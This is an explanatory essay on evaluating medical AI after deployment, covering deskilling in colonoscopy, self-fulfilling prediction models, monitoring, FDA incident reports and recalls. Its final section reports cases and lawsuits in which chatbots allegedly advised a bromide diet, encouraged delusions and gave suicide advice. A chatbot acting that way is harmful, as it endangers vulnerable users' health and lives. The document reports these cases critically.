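During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes any adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI can mark suspicious spots on the video as the camera moves. In one randomised trial that Sánchez describes, AI raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%.

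Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors who are used to AI assistance perform without it. Four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021. The 19 doctors had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had access to AI on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

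The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 patients. After the researchers adjusted for other recorded differences, the odds ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89).

Critics have pointed out that the centres became much busier. They performed 795 colonoscopies in the first three months and 1,382 in the next three, counting those with AI. A doctor in a hurry may withdraw the camera faster and miss more. The patients may also have changed in ways that the records don't show, and the second period fell mostly in winter. The 19 doctors averaged only about 42 unaided colonoscopies each before and 34 after, too few to tell whether most of them got worse or just a handful did.

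The detection rate in the colonoscopies that used AI supports this criticism. It was 25.3%, lower than the 28.4% that the same centres had achieved without AI a few months earlier. AI normally raises detection, so either the doctors had come to rely on it so much that it couldn't make up the difference, or something other than AI had lowered detection for everyone. The second explanation seems more likely, although a gap of three points could also be due to chance.

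Three months is also a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill. Lenharo (2026) reports in *Is AI ruining our skills?* that the researchers think regular exposure to AI can leave doctors less motivated and less focused when they work without it. If so, the problem would be a lapse of attention, which a hospital might fix by keeping the AI on every day. Lost skill would be more serious, because it would still matter whenever the system failed or missed something.

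A Norwegian study has since tested this over a longer period. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while it was in use and after it was removed. The researchers counted the colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After removal | Odds ratio, after against before (95% confidence interval) |
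|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

The odds ratio, which adjusts for differences between doctors, shows practically no lasting improvement among the less experienced doctors. They appear to have kept some improvement because three of them, who had found relatively few polyps from the start, did very few colonoscopies in the last phase.

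Neither group clearly got worse, which counts against the Polish result. But the interval for the experienced doctors is consistent with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. AI had not helped these doctors while they had it, so they had little reason to depend on it. AI also helps most with small adenomas, so doctors could have become worse at spotting growths under 5 mm without changing the Norwegian figures.

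Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Lenharo that researchers need to do more to confirm the effect. An editorial on a separate study by Okumura and colleagues, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the study's results "a reassuring signal". It is reasonable to suspect deskilling in colonoscopy, but so far only one weak study supports it, and there is somewhat better evidence against a large effect.

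A before-and-after study is stronger if it also includes places that never adopted the tool. Fenton and colleagues included such a group in their 2007 study of computer-aided mammography, which uses software to mark suspicious areas on mammograms. The software had been on the American market since 1998. They analysed 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities, seven of which started using the software during the study.

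At those seven, the share of healthy women who correctly got a clear result fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose by about 20%. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, which could have been chance, and the facilities found practically the same number of cancers per 1,000 women as before. Across all 43 facilities, readings with the software were less accurate overall than readings without it. The seven facilities had chosen to adopt it, and their radiologists may still have been learning when to ignore its marks. Even so, regulators had cleared the product, and women were having more biopsies with no clear gain. (Modern AI has done much better, as the MASAI trial showed.)

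### Automatic calls to a rapid response team

Favourable results need as much scrutiny as unfavourable ones. Many hospitals have a rapid response team, usually staff with intensive-care experience, who come to the bedside when a patient on an ordinary ward gets worse. Nahass and colleagues studied an AI alert that called this team automatically. Xi (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* that they found these calls were associated with fewer deaths in hospital and more visits by the team.

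A benefit is plausible. Many alerts fail when a busy nurse or doctor has to decide whether to respond, and an automatic call removes that step. The increase in visits suggests that the system changed care, and the Taiwanese ECG trial showed that a warning about high-risk patients can reduce deaths.

But the objections to the Polish study apply here too, including the one about case mix. Suppose a hospital admits 10,000 patients in one year and 200 of them die. The next year it switches on an alert and also opens a short-stay unit, which admits 1,000 extra patients with minor problems, two of whom die. The death rate falls from 2.0% to 1.8%, although the alert has saved nobody. Statistical adjustment can correct for this only as far as the records describe how ill the patients were.

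A hospital that expects more calls from an AI system may hire more staff for the team that answers them, and the extra staff could save lives even without the AI. If the team doesn't grow, extra calls for some patients may delay help for others. Comparing death rates before and after the purchase can also mislead, because hospitals often buy such a system after a bad year, and death rates then tend to return to normal whatever the hospital does.

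Deaths in hospital are also an awkward measure for this tool. When a rapid response team sees a dying patient, the visit sometimes leads the family and doctors to agree on comfort care. If the patient then moves to a hospice and dies there, the hospital records one fewer death. Counting deaths within 30 days, wherever they happen, would avoid this.

Epic's Deterioration Index, a widely used model of this kind, predicts death or an unplanned move to intensive care. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a review of 22 outside evaluations of Epic's models, in which the index had an average AUROC of 0.79, the highest of any model in the review. As with the ECG model, that accuracy doesn't show whether doctors could save the patients it identifies. The claim that AI saved lives here deserves about as much caution as the claim that it made the Polish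 doctors worse, at least until a randomised trial confirms the benefit.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, which early treatment often prevents. In Thailand, nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to specialists, and patients could wait weeks for a result. Google had built a system that detected the damage in stored photographs with sensitivity and specificity above 90% and could return a result within minutes.

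Beede and colleagues at Google studied what happened when nurses used an AI system to screen patients for diabetic retinopathy. For their 2020 paper, *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, they visited 11 clinics in Thailand, watched the screening and interviewed the nurses.

A good photograph of the retina requires a dark room, because the pupil must be wide. Only two of the clinics had a screening room that staff could darken properly. At the others, nurses took pictures in ordinary light, and many came out dim or blurred. The system was designed to reject images it could not judge reliably. It rejected 393 of the first 1,838 (21%), including some in which a nurse could see the retina well enough.

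Rejecting a poor image is safer than basing an unreliable result on it, but the study's rules required patients whose images were rejected to see a specialist. For some, this meant a long journey and a day without pay, even though their eyes might be healthy. Nurses knew this, and some discouraged patients from taking part. Others spent time retaking photographs while the queue grew.

Slow internet connections caused further delays. Each image had to reach a server before the system could assess it, and an upload could take more than a minute. At one clinic the connection failed for two hours, and the nurses screened about 100 patients that day instead of the 200 they had expected.

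The laboratory accuracy above 90% applied to images that the system accepted, and it could be just as high for the 79% it accepted in the clinics. But a test on stored photographs would not have shown that the system would reject a fifth of images, or that nurses would steer patients away.

Direct observation is very good at finding and explaining such problems, but it is a poor way to measure how common they are. Nurses who know that the observers helped to make the system may be polite about it or follow the instructions more carefully than usual. Either would make the system look better than it was, so the faults that Beede's team found are probably real. But the 11 clinics may have had worse lighting or internet connections than others, and the researchers did not measure whether screening with AI prevented any loss of sight.

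The programme continued, but specialists began to review rejected images together with the patient's records, so a bad photograph no longer meant an automatic referral. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues reported in 2022 on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The system detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who also read the images, and their false alarm rates were almost the same.

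In 2024 Google licensed the system to companies in Thailand and India, which aim to provide six million free screenings over ten years. In 2025 Brant and colleagues reported on 45 sites in India that had used it to screen about 600,000 people. In a sample that specialists checked, the system had detected 97% of the severe cases. Its accuracy has therefore held up in real clinics, despite the difficulties of 2020. It is still unclear from these studies how many of the people with damaged retinas went on to get treatment, and screening can save sight only if it leads to treatment.

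## Why accuracy figures mislead after deployment

When a model predicts a future event, its measured accuracy after deployment depends partly on what people do with its output. If it predicts that a patient will die and doctors respond with better treatment, the patient may live, and the prediction will look like a mistake. If the doctors give up instead, the patient may die, and the prediction will look correct. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) calls this performative prediction. An eye-screening system that reads a photograph is different, because its output can't change whether the retina was damaged when the photograph was taken.

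### One model with three different scores

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients with a serious illness, and a model flags 200 of them as high-risk. Before anyone sees the flags, 40% of the flagged patients and 10% of the other 800 die. That makes 80 deaths in each group, or 160 in total.

The AUROC is calculated from every possible pair of one patient who died and one who survived. With 160 deaths and 840 survivors, there are 134,400 pairs. In 57,600 of them (80 × 720), the model flagged only the patient who died, so it ranked the pair correctly. In another 67,200, it flagged both patients or neither, and each of these ties counts as half. The AUROC is therefore (57,600 + 33,600) ÷ 134,400, or 0.68. For a model whose only output is a flag or no flag, averaging the sensitivity and specificity gives the same answer.

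Now the hospital starts using the model. Doctors might take a flag to mean that treatment is futile and stop offering it, so 70% of flagged patients die. Or they might give flagged patients effective extra care, so only 15% die. In both cases, the other 800 patients get the same care as before.

| | Before use | Flagged patients denied treatment | Flagged patients given extra care |
|---|---|---|---|
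| Deaths among the 200 flagged | 80 | 140 | 30 |
| Deaths among the other 800 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| All deaths | 160 | 220 | 110 |
| Sensitivity | 80/160 = 50.0% | 140/220 = 63.6% | 30/110 = 27.3% |
| Specificity | 720/840 = 85.7% | 720/780 = 92.3% | 720/890 = 80.9% |
| AUROC | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.54 |

A hospital that chose between the two policies by the model's AUROC would keep the one that killed 60 more patients and drop the one that saved 50. If the extra care worked even better, so that only 5% of flagged patients died, the AUROC would be 0.45, which is worse than guessing.

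The AUROC can also rise when patients benefit. Suppose the unflagged patients had been getting a risky treatment they didn't need, and doctors stopped it because the model hadn't flagged them. If deaths in this group fell from 10% to 5%, total deaths would fall to 120 and the AUROC would rise to 0.77. So the AUROC can rise or fall whether patients benefit or are harmed.

### Harmful predictions that come true

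van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when a harmful model will keep a good score. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises once doctors act on it, and harmful if some group of patients does worse than before. They proved that a model can be both.

One example is radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. A medical centre wants to spare patients the side effects, so it uses a model to predict survival and offers the treatment only to those predicted to live longest, who are the patients with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre stops treating the patients who would have gained most. Those patients die sooner, which matches the model's predictions and raises its AUROC.

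The proof covers a simple case in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature, such as whether the tumour grows fast. Before deployment, doctors treated everybody or nobody. Afterwards, they follow the model's threshold exactly and treat only one group, while the mix of patients stays the same. Under these assumptions, if the treatment helps both groups, taking it away from the patients with the worse predicted outlook is certain to be harmful and self-fulfilling. A high AUROC on stored data doesn't rule out this harm, because the result doesn't depend on how accurate the model was before deployment.

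Few hospitals fit this description, since doctors usually have other information and often overrule a score. In simulations, van Amsterdam's team also found harmful self-fulfilling models when the treatment helped some patients and hurt others, even when the treatment effects were not extreme. In some of these cases the AUROC rose by more than 0.1. But the team used no patient data, so the results show that the problem is possible, not how common it is.

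Predictions of death seem most likely to be self-fulfilling where doctors ration a treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule that denies ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to anyone with a predicted chance of survival below 10%. The model might put people with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant in that category. If ECMO later improved enough to save them, nobody would find out, because none of them would receive it.

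A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match the observed ones, so that about 40% of patients given a 40% risk of death die. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has not usefully changed treatment. Either doctors treat patients as they did before, or they have changed treatment only for patients whose outcomes the change does not affect. In the example above, the flagged patients' risk went from 40% to 70% or 15% once doctors acted on the prediction, so the model was no longer well calibrated for them.

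If nothing else has changed, stable accuracy after deployment can mean that a tool has had no effect. This is awkward for regulators because, according to van Amsterdam's team, American and European guidance on monitoring medical AI focuses on whether predictions stay accurate. A hospital could follow that guidance and keep a tool that does nothing.

### What routine monitoring can find

Monitoring is still worthwhile because many faults are unrelated to treatment. The most common worry is data drift, in which the data a model receives gradually comes to differ from the data it was built on. A hospital can check for drift before it knows its patients' outcomes.

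*Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice*, by Faust, Wilson and colleagues, describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors Control Tower, a model that predicts which inpatients need palliative care. The model uses 126 inputs and runs about 80,000 times a day. Twice a week, one of four data scientists spends five to ten minutes on a dashboard that compares the past two weeks of inputs and risk scores with the training data. The dashboard also shows how many values are missing and how many predictions the model made each day, since a day with none probably means something has broken.

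The dashboard showed a gradual fall in troponin tests, which detect damage to the heart. The team found that the laboratory had adopted a new code for the test, which the model did not recognise, and fixed the problem by linking the new code to the old input. Retraining the model on recent records would have been a mistake, because the model would have learned to predict without a test that doctors were still ordering. Database problems also caused faults. In January 2022, an overnight update ran late and caused errors in the morning's scores, and that November a change to the table of diagnoses broke one of the model's queries.

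Faust and colleagues list only a sample of errors, and they don't report whether any patient's care suffered. Their account is good evidence that simple checks catch broken data, but those checks wouldn't detect it if the palliative care team stopped reading the scores.

Alert and override rates reflect what people do more closely than accuracy figures do. A sudden rise in alerts may mean that patients are sicker, that an input has failed or that somebody has lowered the alert threshold. Clinicians may override more alerts because the advice has got worse or because they are tired of it. Fewer overrides may mean that the advice has improved or that staff have stopped checking it before they accept it. Someone has to review a sample of the overridden and accepted alerts to find the cause.

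Outcomes become known only after a model has made its predictions. *Ensuring fair, safe, and interpretable artificial intelligence-based prediction tools* describes a model that predicts whether cancer patients will visit an emergency department within 30 days. Its developers separate leading indicators, which they can check immediately, from lagging indicators, which they can check only after the full 30 days.

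### A change in patients or a change in practice

Suppose the death rate among flagged patients falls from 40% to 15%. The patients may now be less ill, or doctors may be treating them better. If the patients' ages, diagnoses and blood results look the same as before, better treatment is more likely. If flagged patients also get more antibiotics than they used to, and unflagged patients don't, the flags may be why treatment changed.

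A hospital that records only whether it switched a model on can't tell a useless model from a useful one that staff ignored. It has to record each step of the process, which *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) divides into model use, the clinician's decision, the treatment the patient received and the outcome. A clinician may modify the model's recommendation, and a patient may never get the treatment the clinician ordered.

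*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that predicts unplanned readmission to hospital. If doctors book early follow-up appointments mainly for patients the model flags as high-risk, and the appointments work, fewer of those patients are readmitted. The model then appears to raise more false alarms than it would if nobody acted on its predictions.

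Some other biases are harder to spot. Doctors may consult the model only about difficult cases, so its accuracy falls even though the model hasn't changed. An emergency department may be more willing to readmit a patient the model has flagged as high-risk, which makes the prediction come true without the patient being any sicker. Adjusting for these biases requires knowing why each patient got their treatment, which medical records often don't show.

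### A two-way moving target

Comparisons over time are also difficult because developers update an AI system in response to how people use it, and people change how they use it in response to how it behaves. Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google, write in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* that as clinicians and members of the public get used to a generative model, they keep changing what they ask it and what they expect from it. Their questions therefore move away from the ones its developers tested. The researchers think user complaints and reports of serious incidents are unlikely to be enough to monitor such systems.

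A test that finished last year may describe a version of the software that no longer exists and habits that staff have dropped. The remedy is a short randomised deployment with a control group. The software and the staff's habits have little time to change, and the control group accounts for anything else that changes in the same weeks.

A short test may take place while staff are still learning, as in AI Consult's first month in Kenya, and it misses slow harms such as deskilling. A hospital would learn more from several short tests, spread over the years it uses a system, than from one. *AI as an intervention* warns that even adaptive trials, which researchers can modify as results come in, may not keep up with improvements in AI. It suggests "safe micro-randomization", which repeatedly randomizes whether to offer the intervention.

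### Withholding output from a random few

A hospital can keep a small test of this kind running permanently by leaving the system in silent mode for a random fraction of patients.

Suppose the hospital in the example treats 10,000 such patients a year and withholds the flags for 1,000 of them. The model would have flagged about 200 of these. If 80 of the 200 (40%) die, compared with 270 of the 1,800 patients (15%) whose flags doctors saw, the flags are saving lives. If 15% die in both groups, the flags aren't reducing deaths, and something else, perhaps a better drug, has lowered the death rate.

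The withheld group also gives a fair measure of the model's accuracy. If the flags explain the fall in deaths, the model's AUROC will still be 0.68 in that group, although it has fallen to 0.54 among everyone else, and the hospital can see that the model has not got worse. But with 200 flagged patients in the withheld group, the difference in death rates has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so the hospital could easily miss a real benefit of four points.

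The University of Michigan's hospital system phones patients to check on them after they go home. It wanted to know whether a model from Epic predicted readmission better than the LACE index, the score it already used. Ordinary records would have given a biased answer, because the calls might have prevented some of the readmissions that the two tools predicted. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025) point out in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* that pausing an established service can leave its staff without work. Instead of pausing the calls, the hospital system randomly assigned 1,518 patients to get a call or not.

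Of the 876 patients assigned to a call, 152 (17.4%) had an unplanned readmission within 30 days, compared with 124 of the 642 others (19.3%). The difference of 2.0 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from about −2.0 to 5.9, so the calls could have prevented up to about six readmissions per 100 patients or caused up to about two. Among the patients who got no call, Epic's model was only moderately better than LACE at predicting readmission.

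Chen and colleagues also show that combining patients who got a call with those who didn't can lead a hospital to choose the wrong model. If calls mostly help the patients whom one model ranks highest, that model's measured accuracy falls the most, even though it is the best at finding people worth calling. Their correction reweights the patients who got a call to estimate what would have happened without one. With it, a trial of 200 patients could detect Epic's advantage as reliably as a trial of more than 1,000 that used only the group without calls. But the correction depends on good estimates of each patient's risk and of how much a call helps, and 200 patients is a small sample for estimating these.

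Hospitals can also randomise between two versions of an alert, so that no patient goes without one. *Data‐Driven Implementation Trials* reports that NYU Langone Health in New York did this with a non-AI reminder about influenza vaccination. Rewording the reminder barely changed how often it appeared. Staff then removed the button for dismissing it and stopped it from appearing in areas where patients undergo procedures. Alerts fell from 23.1 to 7.3 per patient per day, and doctors ordered vaccinations as often as before.

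### Retraining on data that the model has changed

When a model's accuracy falls, hospitals often retrain it on recent records, which include the effects of the model's own advice. In the example, a model retrained after a year of successful extra care would put the risk of death at 15% for the patients it used to flag. If the threshold for a flag is 30%, it would no longer flag them, the extra care would stop, and their death rate would return to 40%. Retraining on that year's records would bring the flags back. The death rate among these patients would keep falling and rising, even though each version of the model was accurate for the data it learned from.

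If doctors had denied treatment instead, retraining would raise the predicted risk from 40% to 70%, and the denial would seem even better justified.

Chislett and colleagues give the example of QRISK3, a model British doctors use to estimate a person's risk of heart disease over ten years. Doctors may prescribe statins if the risk is high. If developers retrained the model on people whose statins had lowered their risk, it would underestimate the risk of similar people who weren't taking statins.

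One model can also distort the data that another learns from. Michigan Medicine's *Findings underscore the need to track individuals affected by machine learning predictions* describes a simulation based on 130,000 critical care admissions in New York and Boston. In the simulation, retraining could improve a model at first and then make it worse. A model that helps doctors prevent sepsis also prevents some of the deaths that would have followed, so a model later trained to predict death learns from altered records. The researchers want hospitals to track every patient whose care a prediction has influenced.

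Developers could use such a list to give those patients less weight in retraining, as *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests for predictions that treatment is pointless. But the remaining patients would not be typical, because a doctor who ignored a flag probably had a reason, such as a patient who looked much better than the score implied.

Another approach, which van Amsterdam's team recommends, is to predict each patient's risk both with and without treatment. This requires large trials or very complete records of who got which treatment and why. Chislett's team argues that British health services don't have such records, so the only workable option may be to withhold scores for a random group of patients and retrain on that group alone. In the example, a group of 1,000 patients without scores would have only 160 deaths a year, which is few for retraining a complex model.

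### Whether hospitals may withhold a score

Doctors are supposed to do their best for each patient, which includes looking at a useful score if one exists, and most patients would expect them to. A patient in the group whose scores are withheld may miss a treatment that the score would have prompted, and the doctor cannot discuss a risk that the software has hidden.

Chislett and colleagues, however, argue that without a group of patients who get no scores, the model's scores become less accurate for everybody after it is retrained. A score that is too low can lead a doctor to leave a high-risk patient untreated, and such errors add up for as long as the model is in use. Patients without scores can still have any treatment their doctor thinks they need.

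Asking for volunteers would respect patients' choices, but volunteers tend to differ from other people, and a model retrained on them may work badly for groups that seldom volunteer. Randomising whole hospitals or districts would give everyone in one place the same care, but people's care would depend on where they live.

Chislett's team thinks that whether it is acceptable to withhold a model's output depends on the model. SPARRA predicts emergency hospital admissions in Scotland over the following year. Withholding its scores might be acceptable, because family doctors have time to act and plenty of other information. The team argues that withholding the Epic sepsis model's alerts would be a gross violation of research ethics even with consent, because sepsis is an immediate danger and patients in hospital are in no state to agree freely.

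That conclusion assumes that an accurate score helps patients. No study has shown that the Epic alerts save lives, and the kidney alert was almost perfectly accurate but may have caused deaths at two hospitals. If nobody knows whether an alert helps, using it for every patient may expose all of them to a harm that the hospital has no good way to detect. This makes it easier to defend withholding the alert from some patients, even for a dangerous disease.

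Withholding a warning is harder to justify once a good trial has found that it helps patients. If the Taiwanese ECG warning really saves seven lives per 100 high-risk patients, withholding it from a tenth of 1,000 such patients would lead to about seven more deaths. A hospital should not accept those deaths merely to get accuracy figures that the warning hasn't affected. It could instead compare two versions of the warning, or compare patients just above the warning threshold with those just below it, who should be very similar. The second method withholds nothing that patients would otherwise get, but it measures the benefit only for people near the threshold.

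Withholding scores is also easier to justify when a hospital has too few staff to phone every patient, since some will go without a call anyway. At Michigan, the university's ethics board classed the phone-call trial as quality improvement, so the hospital did not need patients' consent. Chislett and colleagues warn that withholding scores without consent could damage trust in the health system. A hospital could reduce that risk by announcing the practice and letting patients opt out, but if many did, the remaining patients would be no more representative than volunteers.

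## Incident reports, recalls and case reports

A single incident report can reveal a harm that nobody planned to measure, because a nurse, patient or engineer can report anything they saw go wrong, while a trial measures only the harms its researchers thought to look for. For example, a GlucOS user went canoeing and lost the low-glucose warnings, which exposed a fault that the proof had not covered.

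Reports are much worse at showing how often a harm happens. Suppose hospitals use one AI device two million times in a year and file 40 reports about it, and use another 4,000 times and file four. The first device has ten times as many reports, but the second has 50 times the reporting rate, with one report per 1,000 uses compared with one per 50,000. Staff also leave many problems unreported. If they reported half of the first device's problems and one in 20 of the second's, each device had 80 problems, which is one in 25,000 uses for the first and one in 50 for the second.

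A report also seldom establishes a cause. It records that a device was in use when something went wrong, but sick patients often get worse regardless of the device.

### The American database of device problems

The FDA collects reports in a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and any malfunction that would probably cause one of these if it happened again. Importers and facilities such as hospitals also have reporting duties, and clinicians can report voluntarily.

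In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) matched 823 AI devices to the database and found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a laboratory instrument that identifies microbes and a glucose meter that works with a phone app, account for 594 of them. In the paper's table, the four product categories with the most reports account for 776, or 82%, so the table doesn't support the paper's statement that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports.

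Nobody can tell from these counts which AI devices are dangerous, because the database doesn't record how often people use each product, and the two manufacturers with the most reports may just be more diligent about reporting.

The reports also have large gaps. None of the 943 gives the location of the event, 73% omit whether the reporter was a health professional (43% for medical devices in general), and 32% omit the date (22% for devices in general). The missing location is a particular problem for AI because a model can work well in one hospital and badly in another.

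Reporters must classify each event as a malfunction, an injury or a death. Of these reports, 91% are of malfunctions and only two are of deaths. Both people who died used the glucose meter, and neither family's account gave any reason to blame it. So the collection, which covers 14 years, contains no death that a reporter attributed to an AI device.

That is less reassuring than it sounds, because the categories were designed for equipment that breaks. A nurse at one bedside couldn't tell that a sepsis alert misses more patients in one ethnic group, or that it is slowly getting less accurate as the hospital's patients change. And a nurse who skipped a check because the alert was silent would probably not think to report the alert. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, a plan for a review of such databases, cites concerns that many adverse events stay hidden.

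### Recalls

In a recall, a manufacturer corrects a faulty product or takes it off the market. The correction may be only a software update, and a recall doesn't mean that anyone was hurt.

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) searched the FDA's recall records for 950 AI devices. They found 182 recall events involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). They counted each pairing of a device with a recall number as one event, so a fault that affected several products counted several times. Manufacturers attributed 109 of the events to diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 to delays or loss of function. When the study ended, 108 events were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

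Of the 182 recall events, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of the device's clearance. Lee and colleagues put this at about double the share for all devices cleared through the 510(k) pathway. The 43% is a share of recalls, not of devices, and only 3.4% of the AI devices had a recall in their first year. A Reuters investigation, which appears in Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), misreads the figure when it describes it as about twice the recall rate of other devices. Even the comparison between shares may exaggerate how early AI recalls come, because many AI devices are new, and a device that has been on sale for 18 months can't yet have had a recall in its third year.

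Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty. This fits the idea that testing on patients catches faults before a device goes on sale. But Lee's team took each device's validation status from the FDA's public summary, which may leave out tests the company did.

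Recalls also depend on how closely a company watches its products. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices and had 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors push these companies to launch too early. Alternatively, big companies may find more faults because they sell more units and employ more people to follow up complaints.

In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) analysed 903 devices from the same FDA list, so the two studies overlap heavily. They found that 43 of the devices had been recalled.

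| | Devices | Devices with a recall |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical performance study reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No clinical performance study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
| Software alone | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

Devices without a clinical study were recalled three times as often as those with one. Whether a device included hardware made a bigger difference, though, and Lee's team did not adjust for it. A scanner's parts can break or overheat however good its AI is.

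Ren's team did adjust for hardware and many other features. For a typical radiology system with no reported problems, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 4.9% without a clinical study (interval 1.6% to 16.8%) and 3.7% with one (1.2% to 12.7%). These intervals overlap almost completely. For devices with missing information, the hazard ratio was 1.39 (0.84 to 3.52). Ren and colleagues still count missing information among the most important factors, because they required only an 80% probability that the risk was higher.

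Their adjustment may also have gone too far, because the model included the kinds of problem reported for each device. If skipping a clinical study leads to problems that then cause recalls, adjusting for those problems hides part of the effect. It is reasonable to suspect that untested devices have more recalls, but neither study reliably estimates how many more.

Two other results are more relevant to harms that appear only in use. Problems with how people used the devices were the most common type, affecting 12 of the 43 recalled devices. For 22 of the 43, the researchers found no matching entry in MAUDE or in the safety notices that manufacturers issue in Europe, though they matched entries by name and may have missed some. A hospital that watched both sources might therefore have had no warning of about half of these recalls.

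### Injuries during sinus surgery

The Reuters investigation focuses on TruDi, a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. The FDA received eight reports about the system, one of them about an injury, in the roughly three years it was on the market without AI. Acclarent, the system's distributor, announced the addition of machine learning in 2021. The FDA then received at least 100 more reports, according to which at least ten people had been injured by November 2025. Fluid from around the brain leaked through one patient's nose. Two others allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both have sued.

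Reports about TruDi rose from fewer than three a year to about 25, which is a reason to look into the device further. But the investigation doesn't include the number of operations, and if surgeons were also using TruDi nine times as often, the rate of reports per operation would not have changed. Publicity about AI may also have prompted more reports.

It is also uncertain whether the AI was involved. Acclarent has said that it identifies parts of the anatomy and calculates the shortest route between two points that the surgeon chooses. Most of the alleged errors concerned the position of the instruments, which a navigation system has to track with or without AI. The same surgeon performed both operations that led to lawsuits, which makes it even harder to separate the effects of the software from those of other factors. If the system kept detailed logs, engineers could replay an operation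 with the AI switched off and see whether the displayed position changed.

Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it only distributed TruDi and did not design or manufacture it. Acclarent's owner, Integra LifeSciences, told Reuters that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong, and that there is "no credible evidence" of a causal connection. Such reports cannot establish that the device caused the harm, nor can they rule it out.

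Other companies gave similar replies. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's AI heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic said that its own review found only one missed event and no harm to patients, and it attributed some of the incidents to "user confusion" or to the way data was displayed. Even if the algorithm worked correctly in those incidents, the product may still have been at fault, because a doctor who misreads a confusing screen can also miss an abnormal rhythm. Samsung Medison, whose subsidiary makes software that allegedly mislabelled parts of fetuses on ultrasound, said that the report did not indicate a safety issue.

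Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI devices. Only 115 of the reports mentioned software, algorithms or programming, so the total is not a count of harm done by AI. However, someone who filed a report after seeing only a wrong result may not have known that software produced it.

### What doctors and lawsuits report about chatbots

A case report is a doctor's published account of one patient. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger et al., 2025) describes a man of 60 who, after consulting ChatGPT, replaced the salt in his diet with sodium bromide for three months. He arrived at hospital paranoid and began to hallucinate. Laboratory tests confirmed bromide poisoning. ChatGPT's role is less certain because the doctors never saw his conversation with it. When they asked it a similar question,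 it mentioned bromide as a substitute for chloride.

Pierre and colleagues (2025) had better evidence. *"You're Not Crazy"* describes a 26-year-old woman who came to believe she could talk to her dead brother through a chatbot. Her doctors read the chat logs, in which the chatbot encouraged the belief. But she had also been sleeping very little and taking prescribed stimulants, both of which can contribute to psychosis.

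Lawsuits contain many more allegations, several of them about suicide or delusions. The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, allege that ChatGPT advised him on suicide, as Arshad (2025) reports in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*. A suit over a murder-suicide in Connecticut claims that ChatGPT told a man that his mother was watching him and that friends and police officers were agents working against him (Fortune, 2025). A man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking before he attempted suicide, according to Carroll (2026) in *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt*.

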